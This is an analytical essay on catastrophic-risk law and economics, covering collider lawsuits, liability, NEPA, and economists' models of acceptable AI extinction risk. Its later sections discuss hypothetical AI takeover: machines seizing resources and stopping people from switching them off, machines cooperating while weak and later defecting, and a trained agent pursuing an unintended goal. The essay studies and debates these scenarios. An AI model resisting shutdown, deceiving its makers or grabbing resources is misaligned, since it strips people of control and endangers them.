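Posner's review board closely resembles one proposed in a bill that Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would create an independent board of scientists and security experts, whose approval federal agencies would need before funding high-risk biology research. Unlike the 2017 committee, the board would be separate from the agencies that award the grants, but it could still block only federal funding.

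The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy. The order sets no other end date for the suspension, so it remains in force in 2026 until that policy is finished.

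## Courts, injunctions and liability

Withholding federal money cannot stop an experiment that someone else funds. The law relies on liability for most private dangers. People who carelessly injure others have to pay for the damage, and that prospect makes them more careful. But liability depends on a lawsuit after the harm, and no one would be alive to bring one after human extinction.

### Why liability fails for the worst accidents

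The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator would. It is also usually cheaper, because courts act only after someone has been hurt. Regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or might never be sued.

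Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The measure prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, so it is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so the measure cuts its own expected payments by only $500,000. In general, if a precaution reduces the probability of an accident by $\Delta p$, the company saves

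$$\Delta p \times q \times \min(L, A),$$

where $L$ is the damage, $A$ is the company's assets and $q$ is the chance that somebody sues and wins. For extinction, $q$ is zero, so liability gives no reason to take any precaution.

Even if a court survived, it might have little to award. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, points out that American common law gives a dead person's estate nothing for the death itself. Statutes let relatives recover their losses, and an estate can claim for suffering before death. But if the world ended instantly, no relatives would survive and no one would suffer before dying.

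Physicists would die in the accident too, and their defenders ask why they would endanger children they love. Johnson answers that physicists might accept a small risk that other people would refuse, since they gain more from the experiment than anyone else, though nobody suspects them of accepting a likely disaster.

In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (2011), Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a way to make liability work for disasters below that level. They sort catastrophes by who causes them and who suffers. In a "commons" catastrophe, such as climate change, a group harms itself, while in an "external" one, such as the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a few parties harm others. For external catastrophes, they would make a single party responsible, require it to have substantial financial resources, and hold it liable for all damage whether or not it was careless. That party would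 also pay a tax equal to the expected losses beyond what it could pay.

The tax would correct the company's incentives in the example above. The company's expected damage beyond $1 billion is $99 million a year. The safety measure would halve that, reducing the tax by $49.5 million a year, so the company would buy it. Because the government collects the tax in advance, the tax would work even if no one survived to sue.

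But the tax depends on the probability of disaster. If the loss is $600 trillion, as Posner assumes, RHIC would owe $60 million a year at his probability, at most $1.2 million under the main European bound, and at most $1,200 under Brookhaven's tightest bound. The federal government also owns RHIC, so it would be taxing itself. Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that money can't compensate people for being killed, so policy on deadly risks should concentrate on prevention.

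### The collider lawsuits

A plaintiff who wants to prevent an accident needs an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires some action. Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, was the first to seek one against a collider. His letter to *Scientific American* was one of those that had started the scare about RHIC. He sued in 1999 and again in 2000 to stop Brookhaven from running the collider. A court dismissed his challenge in 2001, when RHIC had already been operating for about a year.

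In 2008, Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued without a lawyer in Hawaii over the LHC. The defendants were the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American laboratory Fermilab and CERN. According to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, one of the plaintiffs told the *New York Times* that they had concentrated on the American parties and didn't know whether CERN would appear in court. Their main claim relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. They also invoked Europe's precautionary principle.

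Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) for lack of jurisdiction. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) reports that the United States had contributed $531 million to the LHC, less than a tenth of the cost. The U.S. government also did not control the project, so its involvement was too small to make the LHC a major federal action. Gillmor wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. An electrical fault had shut down the LHC a week before the ruling.

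Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, filed a brief through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) because they thought he had misrepresented their earlier submission as support for his case. They argued that his claim was speculative, that he had shown no injury particular to himself, and that withdrawing American money would not stop the project.

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on the different ground that Wagner had no standing to sue. A plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges wrote that "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact" (reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). They added that the destruction of the Earth would not be attributable to the US government's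 failure to write an impact statement, since CERN owned and ran the collider. The opinion was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

The point about control was sound and would have been enough to decide the case. The remark about speculative fear is more troubling, because any unprecedented catastrophe is speculative until it happens. American courts do sometimes hear claims about small risks. In 2006, the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group sue over a chemical that damages the ozone layer, on evidence that put a person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from it at about 1 in 200,000. Brookhaven's loosest revised bound for RHIC allows a larger risk, though it is only an upper limit, while the cancer figure was an estimate of the risk itself. The physicists' argument about particular injury is weaker, because a person whom an accident would kill has a personal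 stake no matter how many others would also die.

European plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a 2008 suit against CERN because the organization's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In Germany, a woman asked the courts to make her government use its membership in CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that the size of the alleged harm did not excuse her from explaining coherently how the experiments could cause it, and that general distrust of physics was not enough. In 2012, an administrative appeals court in Münster also ruled against her, citing CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008.

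The German courts came closest to assessing the physics. They did not test the safety reports, but they did consider whether the claimant had given them a reason to doubt the reports, which no American court did.

### Why the ordinary tests for an injunction fail

Since no judge had decided a collider case on its merits, Johnson tried to work out how one could. He thought an American court could have obtained jurisdiction over CERN in 2009, because Fermilab, in Illinois, was to handle about an eighth of the LHC's data. That may be too optimistic, because courts usually require the claim to arise from the defendant's local activities, and any black hole would come from the collisions at CERN, not from analyzing data in Illinois.

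Courts rarely forbid conduct just because it is careless, since negligence normally requires an injury that has already happened. Johnson's best precedent for an exception is a 1946 Kentucky case in which a coal company wanted to remove the pillars of coal that held up a mine near a railroad. The trial judge refused to stop it because a landslide was unlikely to happen while a train was passing. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

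Taken literally, that principle would also require stopping the trains. The danger in Kentucky was also easier to establish. Everyone knew how undermining a mountain could cause a landslide, and only the timing was improbable, whereas physicists dispute whether the mechanism for a collider disaster exists.

A plaintiff who can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge may have to consider within ten days. Under one version of the test that Johnson examines, plaintiffs must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favor. The end of the world would be a greater hardship than any delay to research, so the only remaining dispute is whether the questions are serious.

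Posner's own formula for preliminary injunctions gives a similar result. As a judge, he wrote in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986) that a court should grant one if

$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, $H_p$ is the plaintiff's harm if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and $H_d$ is the defendant's harm if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose the plaintiff is right only if the collider would destroy the Earth before the trial ends. If that loss is $600 trillion, Posner's figure, and a year's delay to RHIC costs $62 million, the judge should stop the machine when $P$ is above about 1 in 10 million. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero is enough.

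A judge has to decide how much doubt the physics deserves, which requires technical knowledge that judges don't have. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who defended the LHC's safety, suggested that the main paper on black holes might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists from other fields.

American judges normally screen scientific testimony with criteria from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), but Johnson finds that these don't help either. One is whether a theory can be tested, and a theory of planetary destruction can be confirmed only by destroying the planet. Another is peer review. CERN's main paper appeared in a leading journal, while its critics Otto Rössler and Rainer Plaga circulated theirs online. Johnson argues that the online debate was also a form of peer review, which is generous to the critics, since it consisted largely of other physicists explaining why they were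 wrong. The last criterion he discusses, general acceptance among scientists, strongly favors CERN. But the scientists whose acceptance counts are the ones whose judgment is in question, and nearly all of them have careers that depend on such machines.

Johnson thinks cost-benefit analysis fails too. When he changed Posner's value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and the value of the research from $250 million to $350 million a year, RHIC's loss of $100 million became a gain of $1.1 billion. He could make extinction cost nothing by following the common law on death, or $3.87 septillion by valuing every year of life for six billion people until the Sun destroys the Earth.

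### What a judge could examine instead

Johnson proposes that judges ask how likely the scientists are to have made a mistake, since a judge can investigate that without redoing the physics. He sorts the possible causes of error into four groups.

The underlying theory may be wrong, so he would look at how old it is and how fast it is changing. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001, theorists had shown that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating, and a year later William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation, questioned it. In 2008, the argument moved to white dwarf stars.

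The scientists may also have made errors even if their theory is sound. The 2008 argument used eight white dwarfs, and the data for five of them came from a single 2007 paper. If that paper were wrong, only three stars would be left. Johnson adds that the astronomers probably didn't know anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of a collider, and might have checked them more carefully if they had.

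Honest people may also overlook a danger because of the group they belong to. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for bad decisions by close-knit groups that hear little from outsiders and have leaders who prefer one answer. Johnson thought CERN fitted this description. He described a talk there in which Ellis asked anyone who believed microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. The investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster had blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

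Finally, the experts may be biased by self-interest. Five people affiliated with CERN wrote its 2008 safety report. They relied on the paper by Giddings and Mangano, one of whom worked at CERN while the other was about to take a visiting position there. Johnson says that a drug company that assessed its own product this way would cause a scandal. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested a better arrangement, in which one team would make an objective assessment and another would try to prove the experiment was dangerous.

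A court can investigate by demanding documents and questioning witnesses under oath. Johnson's preliminary assessment looked "unpromising for CERN". He still thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

### Objections to Johnson's proposal

Johnson anticipates the objection that if judges stop whatever they can't understand, anyone with a far-fetched theory can halt any research that is complicated enough. He therefore wants judges to be skeptical only for specific reasons, but those reasons apply to almost every large experiment. Big projects have close-knit teams, expensive commitments and new theories, and insiders usually know the risks best, so a court using his criteria might not be able to tell a harmless collider from a dangerous one.

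His method also leaves out the chance of disaster if the safety argument is unsound. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the risk depends on both that chance and the probability that the argument is unsound. Depositions can reveal bias or haste, which raises the probability that the argument is unsound, but estimating the chance of disaster in that case requires physics. Suppose a judge finds CERN's report so compromised that it is as likely to be wrong as right. The judge should stop the machine immediately if the chance of disaster given an error is one in a thousand, but the finding hardly matters if that chance is one in $10^{20}$.

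Johnson's history of abandoned arguments is less damaging to CERN than he suggests. Unruh raised doubts about evaporation but did not refute it, and Giddings and Mangano added the argument from stars as a backup in case black holes do not evaporate. If a court treated every added argument as an abandonment of the earlier one, it would punish scientists for answering their critics.

The law has also become less favorable to such claims. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Johnson relied mostly on older cases with a looser test. Under *Winter*, a plaintiff who proves a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction could still lose. The stricter test avoids the problem of frivolous suits, but only because it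 does not account for the size of the harm, which is the main reason for concern about colliders.

His evidence about conflicts of interest supports ordering an independent review much better than ordering a shutdown, because the review could supply the missing estimate.

### Injunctions and option value

Sunstein applied option value to preliminary injunctions in environmental cases, where a court may halt a project while an agency studies its effects. The delay has drawbacks, but it preserves the option of not building.

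Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had made a related argument in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a proposed port in Maine. He held that starting a project before its environmental study is finished causes harm. Once people have put money and effort into a project, they are reluctant to tear down what they have built, so an unfavorable study is less likely to change the decision. On this view, the harm comes from deciding without the study's findings, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the project will damage the environment.

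That approach would help a collider plaintiff, who can't prove that a catastrophe is likely but may be able to show that nobody independent has assessed the risk. It works only if the study could change someone's mind, because NEPA doesn't forbid harmful projects and an agency that has already decided can complete the study and go ahead. The Supreme Court has also limited the approach. In 1987 it rejected a presumption in favor of injunctions in environmental cases, and in 2010 it ruled that a NEPA violation does not automatically justify an injunction.

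### The duty to analyze the worst case

For eight years, federal rules explicitly required agencies to consider worst cases when they lacked important information about a project's effects. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued the rules in 1978. If an agency could not obtain the information, or could do so only at exorbitant cost, and wanted to proceed anyway, it had to analyze the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

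Courts enforced the rule, which did not dictate agencies' decisions but prevented them from leaving a disaster out of their analysis because its probability was low or unknown. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyze the possible loss of a supertanker's whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, although the Corps considered this very unlikely.

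The Council repealed the rule in 1986, saying it encouraged "endless hypothesis and speculation". The replacement required agencies to discuss low-probability catastrophic effects if the analysis had credible scientific support and was not based on pure conjecture. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort, the Supreme Court confirmed that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis.

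The 1986 version was probably the better rule for most projects, since it excluded fantasies without excluding rare accidents. It is harder to apply to strangelets. Wilczek's remark that a collider might produce them could count as credible evidence, but he and his colleagues also had scientific reasons for thinking a disaster impossible. An agency could have cited the remark to justify including the scenario, or those reasons to justify leaving it out.

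Under this system, courts could review how a federal laboratory treated rare disasters. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit considered whether the Department of Energy had adequately studied terrorism at a planned laboratory for dangerous germs in Livermore, California. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), the judges found that the department had taken the required "hard look" at a direct attack, and accepted its analysis of an outsider or an employee stealing a pathogen. The government won, but only after defending its risk analysis in court. Wagner's LHC suit never reached that kind of review because the machine belonged to CERN.

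Much of this system disappeared in 2025. On President Trump's instructions, the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the requirement to discuss low-probability catastrophic effects, effective April 11. In May, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railroad in Utah, that judges must defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of impact statements. It added that a flawed statement does not necessarily invalidate a project's approval. That summer, the Department of Energy moved most of its own NEPA procedures from binding regulations into guidance.

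The statute is still in force, and since 2023 it has required impact statements to cover "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects. The department would still have to consider whether a new American collider needs such a statement, and opponents could sue over its decision. But no government-wide regulation now provides that an improbable catastrophe can count as foreseeable. The department would make that judgment about its own machine, and a court would be reluctant to overrule it.

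## What these authors said about superintelligent machines

Posner used particle accelerators as his main example of a scientific accident, but he put artificial intelligence in the same class. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of AI, collected his remarks on the subject in a blog post, *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*.

Posner thought that robots with human intelligence might exist "decades, not centuries, hence", and more intelligent ones soon afterwards. People could then become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and the robots might care as little about them as people do about other primates. A robot would not need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous. Without careful programming, he wrote, robots might be "indiscriminately destructive" and turn on their creators. Since technology causes such risks, he thought slowing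 it down might be the right response.

He also feared, in a passage quoted by Mises Daily, that the robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", using mind control to prevent a revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. Parson found his account of the film affectionate and took it as a sign that he was fond of fiction about the end of the world.

The claim about speed comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Posner thought Kurzweil was "probably correct" that a computer with human intelligence would "necessarily roar past it". Kurzweil reasoned that computers already beat people in speed, memory and ease of sharing what they learn, and that a machine that matched people in everything else would keep those advantages. Posner's argument depends on this claim, because a robot only as clever as a person would not outmatch people the way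 people outmatch chimpanzees.

Posner was alarmed by the prospect of superintelligent machines, but Kurzweil hoped that people would merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. The economist David Friedman had described a similar future as the upside of rapid scientific progress, which Posner called "a dubious plus". Posner argued that turning people into "near-gods" might itself count as extinction, since we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us. The analogy is imperfect because the early hominids all died, whereas someone who changed gradually and kept her memories could reasonably say that she had survived.

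Posner added that extinction would be a greater loss than becoming near-gods would be a gain. Whether to take the chance also depends on how likely each outcome is. If extinction were ten times as bad as the transformation was good, the gamble would still be worth taking on average as long as the transformation was more than ten times as likely as extinction.

### Why Posner ran no calculation for machines

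Posner did calculations only for dangers he considered current. He set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of further science, though elsewhere in his book he used "decades" as a warning. McCluskey suspected a different reason, that Posner's expertise in law and economics would be of little use on the problem.

A few decades is short compared with the 50 to 100 million years between strikes by the largest asteroids, but an asteroid could strike next year, and in 2004 nobody was about to build a superintelligent machine. Posner later argued for waiting when a danger is distant, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). He argues that if the disastrous effects of gradual global warming are at least fifty years away, heavy spending now makes little sense, because science will probably find a cheaper solution. The argument is much weaker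 for superintelligent machines, because the same scientific progress would create the danger, and waiting helps only if people learn to control such machines before they learn to build them.

Posner could still have tried his inverse method of dividing yearly spending by the loss. The following calculation is not his, and its spending figure is a guess. Only a handful of people were working on the safety of superintelligent machines in 2004, so suppose that the world spent $1 million a year on it. With Posner's $600 trillion for human extinction, the implied yearly probability is

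$$\frac{\$1 \text{ million}}{\$600 \text{ trillion}} = \frac{1}{600 \text{ million}}.$$

The implied probability is 1 in 6 billion if the true figure was $100,000, and 1 in 60 million if it was $10 million.

The implied probability of 1 in 600 million for superintelligent machines provides very little information. Parson's allowance of $1 million a year for collider safety gave the same figure because the assumed budget and the assumed loss were the same size, though the two dangers have nothing else in common. The near-zero result reflects only that almost nobody was spending money on the problem. It would be useful if it could be compared with an independent estimate, as astronomers can do for asteroids, but nobody had a comparable record for machines.

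A yearly probability is also the wrong quantity for a danger that doesn't exist yet. The chance that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity was practically zero in 2004 but might not be in 2044. Suppose that the world spends $1 million a year for forty years and faces the danger once, at the end. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the spending is worth about $23 million today and the loss about $184 trillion, so the spending implies a probability of about 1 in 8 million. Anyone who put the chance at one in a million would suspect that the budget was too small.

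In his 2008 chapter, Posner himself calls a mismatch of this kind "just a clue", because the right budget depends on what additional spending would achieve. In 2004, nobody knew whether another million dollars would make a future machine any safer.

Posner's fraction also leaves out spending that increases the danger. No one spends money to make an asteroid collision more likely, but governments and companies were already spending far more than $1 million a year to make computers more intelligent. Posner's suggestion to slow technology down is aimed at that spending.

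Option value is better suited to distant dangers. In the 2008 chapter, Posner applies it to a 70 percent chance that warming will cause a $1 trillion loss in twenty years. In his example, spending $100 billion now on better technology is worthwhile because it would halve the $500 billion cost of preventing the loss once a government knows it is coming. Nobody could have estimated these figures for superintelligent machines in 2004. But the example shows that spending now can be justified even when a danger is decades away, which weakens Posner's reason for setting the machines aside.

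### Rebellion or resources

MIRI compares Posner with two writers who did much to shape the later debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. It finds much of his analysis consistent with theirs but sees one major difference. Posner worried that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a machine could be just as dangerous without rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

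1. Give a very capable machine almost any goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible.
2. More computers, energy and raw materials would help it prove more theorems.
3. People need those resources to live, and they might also switch the machine off.
4. If the machine is powerful enough to take the resources and prevent people from stopping it, doing so serves its goal, even if it has no hostility toward anyone.

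MIRI cites a 2012 paper by Bostrom for this argument, but that paper appeared after Posner wrote his book. Bostrom had already published a simple version of it in 2003, about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* contains a good objection to the rebellion story, although it is not directed at Posner. He describes a mistake he calls the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the machine would also have to want them. Similarly, a machine that can rewrite its own code can change its goals, but it will judge any change by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky would not take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't now want people to die. A machine that wanted to serve people would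 likewise have no reason to turn itself into one that resented them.

This doesn't rule out rebellion. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a machine might change its goals by mistake. He suggests that it could check its changes with formal proofs, as engineers do for a chip with 155 million transistors, but in 2008 that was only an idea. A machine might also have had the wrong goals from the start and cooperated only while it was weak, and when it stopped cooperating, its makers would see what looked exactly like a rebellion.

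Yudkowsky warns against predicting what "AIs" will want, because possible minds vary so much, yet the argument from resources covers almost every possible goal. It can do this because many different goals require the same means. But it assumes a machine that always wants more of something. A machine with a task it can finish, or one that also cares about human life, has much less reason to take everything. The disagreement is then about whether engineers can reliably build machines with such limits.

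MIRI's contrast also makes Posner seem further from Bostrom and Yudkowsky than he was. People clear the forests where chimpanzees live for timber and land, not out of hostility, so Posner's comparison describes something close to the danger that machines would harm people by taking resources. The careless programming he mentioned could also be dangerous without a rebellion.

These passages give no reason to fear a machine that people have programmed carefully. Yudkowsky supplies one by separating technical failure, in which a machine doesn't work as its makers expect, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. His example of philosophical failure is a machine programmed to impose communism, or any other political system, by people who sincerely expect it to make everyone happy. Even a carefully programmed machine might discover that the system makes people miserable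 and keep imposing it, because its makers gave it a fixed policy instead of the goal of making people happy.

### Which earlier writers Posner knew

MIRI thinks Posner reached his conclusions independently. It says he "seems to know only of Ray Kurzweil" and names fourteen earlier writers he seems not to have known of, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Bill Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

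Posner's reply to Friedman shows that he had read at least one other author on such futures. Kurzweil's book discusses Moravec, so anyone who read it would have seen the name. In 2008 Posner also quoted *Our Final Hour* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees, which discusses Joy's warnings about robots. Posner may also have known of work that he didn't cite.

The narrower claim, that Posner did not rely on Bostrom or Yudkowsky, is more plausible, and nothing in the passages MIRI quotes depends on their work. If he did not rely on them, his agreement that machines might treat people with indifference is some evidence that the idea was not confined to one small group. His agreement about how fast machines might improve is weaker evidence, because he took that idea from Kurzweil.

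### The response to Posner

McCluskey, who reviewed the book in January 2005, was disappointed that it gave AI so little attention. He thought the problem was "more of an engineering problem" and that better laws were unlikely to solve it.

Yudkowsky was right that a law can't supply missing technical knowledge. He compares the task to building a bridge, where an engineer uses a rigorous theory to choose a design that will hold. Building codes can make every builder follow such a theory once somebody has worked it out, but in 2004 nobody had done so for superintelligent machines. Lawmakers can still delay a project without knowing how to make it safe, and delay was the remedy that Posner suggested. A more serious objection to delay, which Yudkowsky also raises, is that AI might help people overcome other threats to their survival, so slowing it down would leave them exposed to those threats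 for longer.

Bostrom (2009) counted only three serious books on existential risk (threats to humanity's entire future), written by Posner, Rees and the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie put the chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, and Rees thought its odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. Posner wanted to apply cost-benefit analysis, but he called the risk "significant" and gave no overall figure.

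*Global Catastrophic Risks* kept Posner's economics and the argument about machines in separate chapters. Posner wrote about tsunamis, asteroids, bioterrorism, RHIC and climate change, and Yudkowsky wrote about AI. In 2009, Weitzman listed runaway computer systems alongside strangelets as possible fat-tailed disasters, but he did not analyze them. Sunstein developed his principles for worst cases mainly with climate change and terrorism, and he mentioned artificial intelligence as a possible case in his later work on uncertainty.

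Another contributor to the volume was not frightened by reading it. He wrote on the economics site Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause, and that it was unclear whether any other danger, including AI, threatened his life more than flying did. He still thought these dangers deserved study. If seven billion people face a lifetime risk of one in a million and each life is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would therefore be worth $70,000, or $350 at Posner's value of $50,000 a life.

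## The same tools applied to AI policy

Posner did not run a calculation for superintelligent machines in 2004. Economists did in the 2020s, using very different inputs from those for a collider. Posner had guessed that RHIC's research was worth $250 million a year. Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, argued in a talk that AI might raise economic growth above its usual 2 percent a year, which electricity, semiconductors and the internet never did. He thought AI was fundamentally different from nuclear technology because its risk of extinction comes with enormous potential benefits.

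Unlike RHIC, which Congress could have stopped by cutting its funding, the most capable AI systems are being developed by several private companies. Each would keep much of the profit, while everyone would share the danger. Shulman and Thornley add in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if competing developers misjudge the danger by different amounts, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead.

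### Probabilities from surveys

Estimates of the risk are far higher than any for a collider. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on threats to human survival. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The question did not single out AI, and people who work on such threats are likely to think them serious.

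The largest survey is older but less selective. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on the question, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, and 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The mean estimates were above 10 percent. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 5,000 times Posner's figure for RHIC.

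Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions reflected the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. Only about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Shulman and Thornley, who rely on such estimates, concede that small changes in wording shifted the answers implausibly in an earlier survey.

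Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method exists for working out these odds, and that people mean different things by "doom". The physicists' figures for RHIC were upper limits derived from cosmic rays, whereas the figures for AI are opinions. But some steps in the argument about AI have experimental support, and no step of the strangelet scenario does. Shulman and Thornley cite a program that engineers trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept heading right, so it had learned a goal its makers didn't intend. This result doesn't establish a probability of extinction, but it is a reason not to treat the probability as practically zero. Even if the survey's 5 percent is a hundred times too high, the yearly risk is still 50 times the one Posner used.

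### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his first model, the only decision is how many years to run the AI.

1. Running it for $T$ years multiplies consumption by $e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-pT}$, where $p$ is the yearly risk of extinction.
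2. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A $10 million value of life spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year. An average American consumes about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6.
3. One more year of AI brings growth worth $g$ and an expected loss of life worth $p \times v$. People should therefore continue until
$$v = \frac{g}{p}.$$

The AI has to stop at some point because $v$ rises as people get richer. They have more to lose by dying, and an extra dollar does less for them. How fast $v$ rises depends on $\eta$, which also appears in Ramsey's formula and measures aversion to risk. Jones assumes 10 percent annual growth and sets today's consumption at 1.

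| $\eta$ | Value of a year of life at consumption $c$ | Years of AI if the yearly risk is 1 percent | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI if the yearly risk is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 + \ln c$ | 40 | 55 | 33 percent | 0 |
| 2 | $7c - 1$ | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent | 0 |
| 3 | $6.5c^2 - 0.5$ | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people should stop when $v$ reaches 10. If $\eta$ is 1, that takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, and getting there is worth a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If $\eta$ is 2, a rise of 57 percent is enough. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the stopping point is a $v$ of 5, and $v$ is already 6, so nobody should start. Starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent, which is 10 percent divided by 6. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", and choosing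 1 percent instead of 2 would reverse the conclusion about whether to start.

The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With $\eta$ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above 0.8 percent. Jones therefore expects the world's poor to be more willing to take the risk. But extinction would kill everyone, so they can't take it without imposing it on everyone else.

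Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI, and lets AI lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. If $\eta$ is 2, the welfare from a year of life is $7 - 1/c$. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. Jones discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, half of it to allow for ordinary deaths. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent, and total welfare is

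$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + 0.02} = 325.$$

With growth of 10 percent it is

$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.10} \approx 341.7.$$

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which requires a risk below 4.9 percent. If AI also cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the total rises to about 458 and the largest acceptable risk to 29 percent. The table gives Jones's results, including an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

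| $\eta$ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

When $\eta$ is 2 or more, wealth hardly matters and longer life matters a great deal. Jones (2025) remarks in slides for a later talk that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy what they have. To an individual, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so a technology that cures enough disease can justify a large risk of extinction.

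That result depends on a view of extinction that many people reject. Jones's planner regards the certain death of a tenth of the population as no better than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that people who see a difference would accept less risk. Giving future generations more weight doesn't reliably lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, cutting the discount rate by about 1.5 points lowers it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when $\eta$ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises it from 30 to 91 percent because all the later generations would live longer too, a result that will probably not persuade anyone who worries about whether those generations will exist.

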